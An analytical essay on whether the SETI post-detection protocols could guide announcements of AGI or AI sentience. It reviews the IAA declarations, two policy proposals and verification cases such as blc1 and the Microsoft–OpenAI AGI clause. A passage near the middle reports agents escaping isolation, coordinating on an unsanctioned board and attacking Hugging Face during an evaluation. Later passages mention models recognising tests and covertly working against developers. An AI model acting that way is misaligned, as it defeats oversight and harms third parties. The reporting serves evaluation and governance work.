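# SETI post-detection protocols as a model for announcing AGI or AI sentience

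## What the SETI declarations require, from 1989 to 2026

Scientists working in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, look for intelligent life and technology beyond Earth, mainly through astronomy. Since 1989 they have had voluntary written rules, usually called post-detection protocols, for what to do when someone believes they have found another intelligence. The rules come from the SETI Committee of the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a non-governmental organisation founded in 1960 and based in Paris.

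People who build or study AI systems may face a version of the same question. A company might believe it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do the range of intellectual work people can. Or a researcher might conclude that a system is conscious, meaning it has subjective experience of any kind, or sentient, meaning it can have conscious experiences that feel good or bad. A few writers have suggested that such claims need something like the SETI rules. To judge the small literature that makes this comparison, readers first need to know what the SETI rules require, and of whom.

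### The nine principles of 1989

The committee's first text was the IAA's *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). Its nine principles apply to "the discoverer", which is any person, research institute or government agency that believes it has found a signal or other sign of extraterrestrial intelligence.

Before any public announcement, the discoverer should verify that extraterrestrial intelligence is a more plausible explanation of the evidence than any natural or human-made cause. The 1989 text sets no threshold and lists no checks for this test. If the evidence fails it, the discoverer may still publish the evidence as they would any unknown phenomenon.

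Before going public, the discoverer should also promptly tell the other parties to the declaration, so that they can look for the signal from other sites and set up a network to monitor it continuously. Those parties should say nothing publicly until they know whether the evidence is credible. The discoverer should inform the relevant national authorities too. Under the 1989 rules, a government could therefore hear of a candidate (an unconfirmed detection that has passed first checks) well before the public did.

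Once the evidence looks credible, the discoverer informs the Secretary-General of the United Nations and alerts astronomers around the world through the Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams, which distributes urgent notices. Seven named institutions should receive the news and all the relevant data at the same time. Among them are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, and the IAA itself. A confirmed detection then goes to the public "promptly, openly, and widely", and the discoverer has the privilege of making the first announcement.

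The remaining principles govern what happens afterwards. The discoverer should give scientists everywhere the data they need to confirm the detection and store the records permanently. If the evidence is a radio signal, the parties should ask the ITU to protect its frequency from interference. Nobody should send a reply until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place. The committee left the procedures for these consultations to a separate agreement. The ninth principle provides for an international committee of scientists and other experts to be formed after a credible detection. Its members would come from a list of willing people that the IAA keeps up to date.

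The notice to the Secretary-General draws on Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the 1989 preamble quotes. Under that article, states conducting activities in outer space agree to inform the Secretary-General, the public and the scientific community of the nature, conduct, locations and results of those activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". The committee reused that phrase in its principle on storing data.

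Article XI is a weak legal basis for a duty to disclose. According to the International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026), the obligation rests primarily on states, and the article is not strictly a mandatory reporting regime. International law does not directly bind a university or a company, though a state can collect information from them through its licensing rules. States have made only slightly more than sixty submissions that refer to the article. It is also unclear whether listening with a telescope on the ground counts as an activity in outer space. In *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, Gertz (2016) concedes a similar point about sending messages from the ground, which the treaty does not explicitly address. Article XI gave the 1989 committee a precedent for openness and an official to notify, the UN Secretary-General.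 Later versions of the declaration keep the Secretary-General on the list of recipients but no longer cite the treaty.

### The 2010 revision and the unfinished rules on replies

On 30 September 2010 in Prague, the committee unanimously adopted a shorter text with eight principles, available as the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*. It dropped the duty to alert all the other parties before an announcement and the duty to inform national authorities. The discoverer verifies the detection with other investigators, whether or not they have signed. The discoverer need not make these checks public while they are under way, and should not announce a detection until they are complete. The 2010 text also added the Rio scale, which rates a claimed detection from 0 to 10 by combining its importance and credibility.

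Its rule on replies was stricter than the one from 1989, which required only consultation. Signatories would not respond to a signal without first seeking the "guidance and consent" of a broadly representative international body, such as the United Nations.

By then the committee had tried to write the separate agreement that the 1989 text called for. The IAA's *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) would have had the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space discuss whether to send a message, with the discussion open to every interested state and aiming at consensus. The General Assembly would then consider making the decision itself. Any message would go out on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see its content before transmission. States should not cooperate with attempts to communicate that ignored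 these principles. The IAA presented the draft to the UN space committee in 2000, together with the 1989 Declaration. The separate agreement is still missing, and the 2026 text again leaves the procedures for consultation to "a separate agreement, declaration, or arrangement".

### What changed in 2026

The current version is the IAA's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dated 1 June 2026. The table compares it with the original.

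| | 1989 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules address | Parties to the declaration | Everyone taking part in SETI; no signatories |
| Scope | A signal or other evidence, with practical steps mostly for radio | All technosignatures: observable evidence of technology that extraterrestrial beings built or used |
| While checking | Tell the other parties and national authorities; no public announcement | No duty to disclose; statements may be necessary to dispel rumours |
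| Written evidence | Data to seven institutions and to scientists generally | A peer-reviewed verification report with data, analysis and results |
| Failed candidates | Discoverer may publish them as an unknown phenomenon | Prompt, clear correction of any candidate already reported |
| Researchers | No provision | Institutions should protect their safety and careers; individuals may decline media contact |
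| Archives | Permanent storage | At least two repositories in different places |
| Expert body | Forms after a credible detection | Standing Post-Detection Sub-Committee |
| Replies | None before international consultations | None pending the outcome of consultations through the UN and similar bodies |

Some of this is a change of emphasis, since the 1989 wording already covered "other evidence" besides signals, and the freedom to keep quiet during checking dates from 2010. The 2026 rules, though wider in scope, leave out extraterrestrial life in general, such as microbes, and unidentified phenomena in the Earth's atmosphere. Cooper (2026) reports in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that Garrett, the Manchester astrophysicist who chairs the committee, drew the line at 100 kilometres above the ground. The committee had discussed UFO claims, but most members opposed including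 them because they did not think the claims were scientifically rigorous.

The end of the signatory system matters more. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) explains that the drafting group came to see the rules as the collective responsibility of the whole SETI community, so no particular organisation or person needed to sign. There is also a practical argument for dropping signatures. Garrett told Cooper that the discoverer will more than likely be an astronomer who finds an anomaly while looking for something else. Such a person would not be on any list of signatories. They may also not know that the rules exist, and dropping the signatures does not solve that problem.

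From 1989 to 2026, the declarations have left the discoverers to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Both the 2010 and the 2026 texts call for a public report once their fellow investigators agree and the detection is established "to a degree of certainty judged by the discoverers to be credible". The discoverers do not need approval from the IAA or any other outside body, and no numerical threshold applies. The 2026 text adds peer review of the verification report but does not settle whether the review must finish before the announcement.

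The rule on independent confirmation is also less strict than some accounts suggest. *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026) describes a rule that nobody should announce contact until independent organisations using different instruments have authenticated the evidence. In the text itself, verification "should ideally include" such observations. The 2026 text also drops the 2010 warning against premature disclosure. Discoverers who speak early must now label speculative or unconfirmed statements as such, and correct the record if a reported candidate turns out not to be extraterrestrial. This is still far less open than the proposal in Forgan and Scholz's *#FoundThem* (2016) to publish every candidate immediately, alongside its data. The Rio scale has also been removed, and *What Happens After First Contact* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) reports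 that a commitment to up-to-date science and risk communication replaces it.

The committee's October 2024 draft was stronger on replies than the 2010 wording, and its August 2025 draft was weaker, according to Garrett and colleagues. Under the final text, no reply is to be sent while consultations continue, and the word "consent" no longer appears. The text does not specify who would be bound if the consultations ended in a refusal. It also does not cover messages that people send into space before any detection, known as METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence), which a footnote treats as a separate subject.

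### Who had a say

The revision took about four years. The committee set up a task group in 2022, showed a first draft in Milan in October 2024, and asked its own members for comments in spring 2025. About 15% of them replied. In August 2025 the group sent a new draft to over 350 people and gave them three weeks to respond. The recipients included the committee's members, a wider mailing list of SETI researchers, a network of early-career scientists, a research group on post-detection questions at the University of St Andrews, and about 25 specialists in space law. Garrett and colleagues count 30 responses on the draft's content. Of the 27 people who gave the draft an overall rating, over 70% rated it 8 or higher out of 10.

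The IAA says in its press release, *The International Academy of Astronautics Adopts Updated Declaration of Principles* (2026), that the process "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners". That figure matches the number of invitations and is accurate only if receiving an invitation counts as involvement. Fewer than one in ten of those invited in August sent comments on the text, and the high ratings came from roughly twenty people.

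This need not mean the community dislikes the rules. The respondents who described themselves came from several continents and from fields ranging from physics to law, and people with no objection often do not fill in forms. Still, the responses are weak evidence of broad endorsement. The committee approved the final text in a vote between December 2025 and January 2026. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports only "a very high approval rate among voters" and gives no vote count. The IAA's Board of Trustees then adopted the text.

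### Voluntary rules and their critics

People in the field acknowledge that the rules are not law. The SETI League, a membership organisation of amateur and professional searchers, was the first body to sign the 2010 version, and it noted in its announcement that the provisions were not binding (SETI League, 2010). *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) describes the 1989 text as having "no binding force" but being widely known among SETI researchers.

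Gertz, a former chairman of the board of the SETI Institute, thinks this is wholly inadequate. No government recognises the principles as law, and no Chinese SETI scientist had pledged to follow them when Gertz wrote in 2016. Gertz also finds the principles too general. They don't specify who would own an alien probe, for example, and there is no system for vetting information before release. People might also not follow them in the excitement of a real detection, when a student intern who has never heard of them could post the news online. Gertz wants national laws, an amended Outer Space Treaty and a standing committee that reports to the UN Security Council. Centauri Dreams' *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020) also calls for binding treaties, but describes them as a long shot.

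Parts of this criticism are out of date. The 2026 text covers social media, rumours and the exposure of individual scientists. The IAA SETI Committee's *Notes from the Chair* (2025) records that a representative of SETI in China reported to the committee's October 2025 meeting, although a researcher's report does not commit the Chinese government or the operators of its telescopes. The central complaint still holds, because a discoverer who ignores the rules faces no penalty.

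In a 2020 paper, Wisian and Traphagan argued that states might fight to monopolise communication with another civilisation, and that SETI facilities should therefore adopt security like that of nuclear power plants. Wright and colleagues reply that such a conflict would require many conditions to hold at once. For instance, the signal would have to be strong enough to carry dense information yet so weak that only the largest telescopes could receive it. They think heavy security could itself provoke the suspicion it is meant to guard against, and they recommend sharing data openly, working further on the protocols and keeping policymakers better informed.

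*Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) defends the voluntary approach while granting much of what the critics say. It accepts that the rules bind only those who choose to follow them, which leaves out a state that treats a signal as a security matter or a company that treats it as a commercial asset. Large companies now have the computing power, the AI and in some cases the receiving stations to pursue a signal alone, and nothing obliges them to disclose what they find. Since no protocol can compel everyone to be open, Garrett argues that the realistic aim is a public scientific record that people trust enough to check other claims against. Garrett answers the charge of vagueness by saying that the Declaration is short by design and that supplementary guidelines will fill in the detail. Drafts already exist on communicating risk and on the safety of scientists.

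This defence of the rules is reasonable for scientists, whose standing depends on other scientists believing them, but weaker for an organisation that can profit from a discovery without convincing anyone else that it is real.

Hatfield and Trueblood (2020) point out in *SETI and Democracy* that the 1989 text does not define what would count as an international consultation. This is the oldest gap in the declarations, and the supplementary guidelines have not yet dealt with it. Hatfield and Trueblood consider decisions by scientists, by politicians, by referendum and by citizens' assemblies of randomly chosen people, and conclude that no single method would be enough. In a survey of 2,000 UK adults that they commissioned in 2019, 11% preferred a citizens' assembly. Asked how they would vote in a worldwide referendum, 56% said they would vote to make contact and 13% said they would vote against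 it. The 2026 text narrows the question a little by naming the United Nations as a place for the talks, but it does not specify who takes part or how they reach a decision.

Astronomers have never confirmed a detection, so candidate signals have tested only the early steps of the rules. Newspapers reported one candidate, the radio signal blc1, while astronomers were still analysing it, and it turned out to be interference from human technology. Nobody has yet had to notify the Secretary-General of a confirmed detection or wait for international agreement on a reply.

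## Two proposals to adapt the SETI rules to AI

Only two published proposals appear to explain in any detail how to treat the arrival of AGI the way SETI researchers would treat a detection. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants a new institute to look for AGI and prepare for its discovery. The AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik want a research programme that leads to international protocols.

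*The Search for Internet Intelligence* (2011), an older post on the technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, borrowed SETI's search but not its rules for announcements. Kelly, who was working on the idea with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, invited volunteers to look for a mind emerging from the global communications network. He pointed out that SETI astronomers look for anomalies against a lifeless background, where any life-like pattern is big news, rather than for intelligence itself. The internet carries human messages, so life-like patterns are normal there, and a searcher would need a definition of intelligence to filter them out. The same difficulty arises with language models, which learn from human writing. Kelly asked readers what minimal proof would convince them, but did not discuss what anyone should do with the proof.

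Some SETI scholars have also discussed how AI might affect the detection of an alien signal and the response to it. The Penn State SETI Symposium's *The Alien in the Machine* (2023) is the programme of a two-day session on the subject. Its speakers asked whether people would distrust a detection that relied on AI, whether AI could help gauge world opinion about a reply, and whether an incoming signal might contain a dangerous alien program. None of the talks dealt with announcing an AI system made on Earth.

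### Castro's institute

In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Castro calls for a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute. The article probably dates from late 2023, because Castro mentions that year's campaign for a six-month pause in AI research and rejects the international panel on AI safety that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed that October.

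The institute would seek consensus on the signs of AGI, on tests and levels of AGI, and on what researchers should do if they identify it. Companies and universities that volunteered to cooperate would report their results to the institute, which would act as a global clearing house for evidence. Whistleblowers could also tell it about researchers who were hiding results. Castro thinks this would spare companies from writing the tests and post-detection rules themselves.

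Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst who also writes for the Center, took the idea to US senators on 6 December 2023. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) adds that the institute's protocol would cover whom to notify and how. Omaar distinguishes the institute from a proposed "AI Safety Project", which would use large computing resources and access to models to speed up safety research. SAGI would only look for signs of AGI and alert the world if it found them. Omaar doesn't specify whether SAGI would also have access to the models. Without access, it would depend on what companies chose to send and what whistleblowers leaked. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) later formally recommended the institute to address the risk that AI becomes "God-like", and classed it as a nonregulatory policy.

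That label fits Castro's aim of offering something lighter than the other institutions under discussion. Castro worries that frightened policymakers will hold back useful innovation. Castro thinks a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could not give clear and timely advice, because research on AGI is much less mature than climate science and experts disagree. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would treat AI as equivalent to nuclear weapons and probably lead to heavy restrictions. Both would try to manage the safety of AGI before anyone knew whether AGI was possible.

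By contrast, people can search for something without assuming that it exists. Castro recalls a 2009 editorial in *Nature* that described SETI as "marked by a hope, bordering on faith", and Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Castro argues that both believers and sceptics could accept the institute as a compromise, even if AGI turns out to be a "perpetual mirage".

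### Is AGI still like an alien invasion?

Castro's case rests on a comparison that Omaar made in June 2023, just after AI industry leaders and researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous*, Omaar (2023) replied that the same reasoning would make alien invasion a global priority. Many astronomers think intelligent aliens might exist, and Stephen Hawking warned that they might come as conquerors. Yet governments have not stopped exploring space or restricted spacecraft development, so Omaar saw no reason for them to slow down AI. Castro adopted the premise and called both risks "hypothetical, unprovable, and potentially catastrophic".

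The comparison was weak even in 2023, because a company that trains more capable models may eventually produce what people are worried about, while a company that develops a better spacecraft does not create aliens. Astronomers began SETI to find out whether anyone is there, not to defend against invasion, and the Declaration contains no plan for dealing with a hostile visitor. It is a model for announcing a discovery, a much narrower task than handling the "doomsday scenarios" of Castro's title.

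By late 2026, some of the risk is no longer hypothetical. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI said that it then rewrote its safety rules and strengthened its monitoring and security, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). The same article quotes Anthropic as saying that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions.

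The break-in does not show that AGI exists or that it would wipe out humanity, but outside investigators could examine what the agents did and form a view of their motives, which nobody can do with an alien fleet. Castro's remark that "today's AI models" were not the ones provoking existential fears was about the models of 2023 and is hard to repeat now.

Parts of the institute still make sense without the premise. Agreed tests, a place to send evidence and a channel for whistleblowers all become more useful as systems get closer to whatever threshold the experts might set. Castro's reason for preferring the institute to stronger bodies is weaker, since regulators now have real incidents to deal with whether or not anyone has built AGI. The break-in also exposes a problem with the trigger, because an institute that waits for AGI would have had no reason to act in July, even though the agents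 did harm whether or not they were AGI. Castro says the institute would not replace safety research or product regulation, so the proposal can accommodate such cases, but it covers less of the danger than its title suggests.

Castro also hopes that the United States and China could cooperate on identifying AGI, since SETI research carried on through the Cold War. For example, the American AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took part in a 1971 conference in the Soviet Union on communicating with extraterrestrials, according to the Penn State programme. But the scientists at that meeting had no detection to keep secret, while a state or company with AGI would have a valuable technology and much more to lose by sharing the evidence.

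### Begoli and Sadovnik's research programme

Begoli and Sadovnik made their proposal in April 2025, in one of three essays that the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published together as *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Their complaint, nearly the opposite of Castro's, is that too little is being done. They say that companies such as OpenAI are trying to create AGI but study its safety and social effects only as far as their leaders see fit, and that universities lack the resources for a significant effort. They grant that many scientists doubt current methods will lead to AGI, but argue that even a small chance justifies serious preparation.

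The first step would be to define AGI. SETI researchers chose to look for certain narrowband radio signals, which they believe only intelligent life produces. AGI has no comparable marker. People disagree about which skills make up intelligence, and about whether a "general" system must be able to do everything a human can. Begoli and Sadovnik want computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and others to settle these terms. These experts would also have to decide whether a true AGI must be conscious, although the essay notes that most people think intelligence doesn't require consciousness.

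The next step is measurement. When astronomers find a candidate signal, experts check its type, look for repetition and ask other facilities to observe it. For AI, Begoli and Sadovnik consider the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human in conversation, no longer sufficient. They suggest IQ tests as a baseline for one dimension of intelligence, along with tests of creative problem-solving, rapid learning, reasoning and goal-directed behaviour. They caution that psychologists designed these tests for humans, and that a machine might score very high on an IQ test yet fail much simpler tasks. It might also have abilities that no existing test measures. The essay therefore calls for new evaluations, but doesn't propose any or set a pass mark.

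The post-detection rules come in only after this. Begoli and Sadovnik admire their emphasis on validation, transparency and international cooperation, and want "internationally recognized AGI protocols" with the same aims. These protocols would apply best practices in safety and open a discussion of whether AGI is a new form of life, what rights it has and how to contain it. They call for transparency throughout "the entire process", whereas the 2026 Declaration lets discoverers keep unfinished checks private.

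Begoli and Sadovnik concede that the analogy "can go only so far". People would make AGI, and would probably engineer it gradually, so detecting it might take years or even decades. Contact with extraterrestrials could happen very suddenly, and people have no control over whether extraterrestrials exist. These differences deserve more than the short paragraph they get, because the SETI rules start to apply when somebody finds something, and gradual development may never produce such a moment. Developers, unlike astronomers, can also decide whether to create the thing at all, so a protocol for AGI could set conditions on training a system as well as on announcing it, a possibility the paper does not discuss.

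### What the proposals would require

Castro proposes that policymakers set up a single institute. Begoli and Sadovnik describe a "SETI for AGI" project but do not say which organisation would run it. Both proposals are modelled on the SETI Institute, and neither mentions the IAA, which leaves discoverers to judge their own evidence. Castro's institute would gather everyone's evidence, and in Omaar's version it would also identify when anyone had developed AGI. No SETI body has such a large role, but the change is probably sensible because an AI developer can profit from its own announcement.

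AGI triggers both schemes, but someone still has to write the definition they would use. Neither clearly obliges anyone to follow it. Castro makes participation voluntary. Begoli and Sadovnik don't explain what "internationally recognized" means, and the phrase could describe a treaty or an industry standard.

Neither proposal contains draft clauses, includes the duty to correct a mistaken claim, or requires a developer to consult anyone before putting a newly identified AGI to wider use. But Castro's whistleblower channel goes beyond the Declaration, which gives researchers nowhere to report concealment.

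Castro does not mention sentience. Begoli and Sadovnik raise consciousness as a problem of definition and ask about rights, but they offer no test for consciousness or sentience and no procedure for announcing a positive result. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas give more specific guidance in their principles for AI consciousness research, which are not part of the SETI comparison.

### The 2026 Declaration, step by step

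The table pairs each of the eight principles in the IAA's 2026 Declaration with its nearest AI equivalent. The equivalents are original to this report, and neither Castro nor Begoli and Sadovnik propose them in this form.

| Step in the 2026 Declaration | Nearest AI equivalent | Who would have to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the candidate, ideally with several organisations, instruments and methods | Separate teams test the same version of the system with different methods | The developer, by granting access; outside evaluators |
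| 2. Communicate honestly during checks, correct failed candidates and protect researchers | Label unconfirmed claims, withdraw mistaken ones and protect staff who speak to the press or decline to | The developer, as publisher and employer |
| 3. Report a confirmed detection to the public, scientists and the UN, with a peer-reviewed report | Publish the tests, results and reasoning; notify governments and the UN | The developer; governments and the UN, by naming an office to receive the notice |
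| 4. Keep monitoring; archive the data, methods and code in two places | Keep testing; preserve the system exactly as tested, with its logs and the test code | The developer; an independent custodian for material too sensitive to publish |
| 5. Keep tamper-proof records and protect the signal's frequency | Keep tamper-proof logs; prevent theft, alteration or deletion of the tested version | The developer; a regulator, if the duty is to be enforceable |
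| 6. Maintain a standing advisory sub-committee with members from science, ethics, law, social science and communication | Appoint a similar panel before anyone makes a claim | A body independent of developers, such as Castro's institute |
| 7. Send no reply while international consultations continue | Hold back wider release, new permissions and mass copying; for a sentience claim, also hold back deletion | The developer, by waiting; governments, by consulting |
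| 8. Follow the law and work with ethicists and legal authorities | Agree on standards for handling the evidence and, for a sentience claim, for treating the system | Developers, ethicists and regulators |

The developer appears in almost every row, just as the discoverer does in the Declaration. But the discoverer does not own the signal. Other observatories can observe the same patch of sky without permission, while outsiders often cannot examine an unreleased AI system unless its developer allows it.

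The rule on replies is the hardest to adapt to AI. An astronomer can leave a signal unanswered for years and lose almost nothing. By the time anyone identifies a system as AGI, its developer may already have exchanged messages with it for months and sold access to millions of customers. Pausing would then interrupt a service that people use and cut off the income from it, perhaps while a competitor carried on.

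## Verifying a claim of AGI or sentience

Under the 2026 Declaration, discoverers should verify a candidate before they report it, but they decide when they are certain enough. The best-documented example is astronomers' check of blc1, a radio signal that newspapers reported too early. It gives a fair idea of what a check on an AI system would need.

### How astronomers ruled out blc1

In April and May 2019 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia observed Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun, for 26 hours, mainly to study its flares. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded SETI programme, searched the same observations for narrowband signals, which occupy only a few hertz of the radio spectrum.

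The telescope alternated between about 30 minutes on the star and 5 minutes on a reference object elsewhere in the sky. A signal from the star should disappear when the telescope turns away, while strong local interference usually appears wherever the telescope points. The team also looked for drift, a gradual change in frequency that occurs when the transmitter and receiver accelerate relative to each other, as they would on two rotating planets.

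*A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software recorded 4,172,702 hits, of which 5,160 appeared in several observations of the star and in none of the reference observations. The team inspected plots of these hits, discarded those that continued faintly when the telescope pointed away from the star, and treated any in a band with registered transmitters as suspicious. Only blc1, at 982 MHz, passed every filter. Official registers listed no transmitter on its frequency within 1,000 kilometres.

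The Guardian reported the signal, blc1, on 18 December 2020, ten months before the two scientific papers came out in *Nature Astronomy*. Astronomers had already observed the star again on three days that November and found nothing. They looked once more in spring 2021, for 12 hours a day over five days, and still found nothing. That counted against blc1 but could not rule out a real transmitter, which might have stopped.

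*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the other tests. The equipment had worked normally. Cars, aircraft, satellites and space probes would all have produced the wrong frequency drift. The drift was roughly what a transmitter in the Proxima Centauri system could produce, so the candidate still looked promising at this stage.

Then the team searched the same observation for similar signals at other frequencies. They found 111 that drifted in proportion to blc1. The software had rejected all of them earlier because they also appeared in the reference observations. Of these, 36 had the same shape as blc1, and a further search found 27 mirror images that drifted the opposite way. The frequency gaps between blc1 and three of its lookalikes were multiples of about 2 MHz, a common frequency for the clocks in digital electronics.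 Sheikh and colleagues concluded that blc1 was a by-product of human-made signals mixing inside electronic equipment. Its strength had happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's movements. They never identified the equipment, but they only had to establish whether the signal came from Earth.

The check worked because the team had defined what it was looking for precisely enough for software to search for it, and knew a great deal about what else could produce it. The team also relied on outside institutions. Australia's national science agency runs the telescope, and regulators keep the registers of transmitters. Anyone can download the data. But the check was less independent than the Declaration recommends, since every repeat observation used the same telescope and receiver. The ten-step checklist from the case ends with observations on other instruments, and the team advises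 using two sites at once where possible.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

There is no agreed definition of AGI against which to verify a claim. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but does not specify whether manual work counts or whether the system must outperform an average worker or an expert. Other definitions are about mental abilities. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaced the single threshold with levels based on the share of skilled adults that a system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities that psychologists measure in people, including long-term memory. A system that did most paid office work but could not form lasting memories might come close to meeting the charter's definition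 and still not meet the one in *A Definition of AGI*.

For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI also needed a way to tell when OpenAI had achieved AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end at that point. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from 2019 onwards. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes, an undisclosed 2023 agreement set a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

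A profit figure is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it doesn't measure what a system can do. A popular product with narrow abilities might pass, while a system that could do any intellectual task might fail if competitors kept prices low. The test also referred to the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run until 2032 regardless.

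On paper this was a stricter check than the SETI rules provide, because the discoverer no longer made the final decision. But the announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or what definition they would apply. A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the contract contained a definition, which had not changed. The companies did not publish it, so outsiders could not have judged whether the panel applied it properly.

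The arrangement lasted six months. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that the payments would continue through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The new terms mention neither AGI nor the panel. Willison, The Verge and the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) interpret them as the end of the clause.

Neither company said it dropped the clause because nobody could verify AGI. They were also renegotiating much else, including OpenAI's freedom to use other cloud providers, and may simply have wanted predictable payments. Still, the clause had obvious weaknesses as a method of verification. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI stood to save money at Microsoft's expense. If AGI emerges gradually, as Begoli and Sadovnik expect, the panel would have had to pick one date from a long period in which experts could reasonably disagree, and that date would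 have decided who got the money. The companies solved the problem by using calendar dates instead, which a protocol for announcing AGI can't do.

### Would a narrower threshold help?

A developer can set a threshold for one measurable ability instead of general intelligence. Anthropic does this for the automation of AI research, and its experience in 2026 suggests that a narrower target is of limited help.

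In February Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the same document, where it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had access to the private figures, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section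 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR later estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That range is too wide to say with confidence whether progress had doubled. Anthropic and METR had a number to debate, which the Microsoft and OpenAI announcements did not offer, but two careful readers of the same evidence could still disagree about whether the system had crossed the threshold.

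### Who could repeat the test?

Outsiders need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, but with that permission, repeating a test could be easier than repeating a SETI observation. The blc1 signal never came back, but a developer that keeps the tested version of a model can let others run the same test on it many times.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because serious risks can arise while a company uses a model internally. It also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, meaning that models may recognise that they are being tested. Both points apply to a claim of AGI. A company would probably use such a system internally before selling it, and the system, unlike a radio signal, might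 behave differently when tested.

In October 2026 Anthropic began to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish reasoned conclusions.

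METR published its first report under this arrangement three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They were allowed to disclose the redactions and list what was missing. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text, and the company declined. Byrne (2026) wrote back on 4 December to request a copy in confidence, arguing that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee.

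OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four organisations. The table compares the arrangements, using the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Main limits |
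|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
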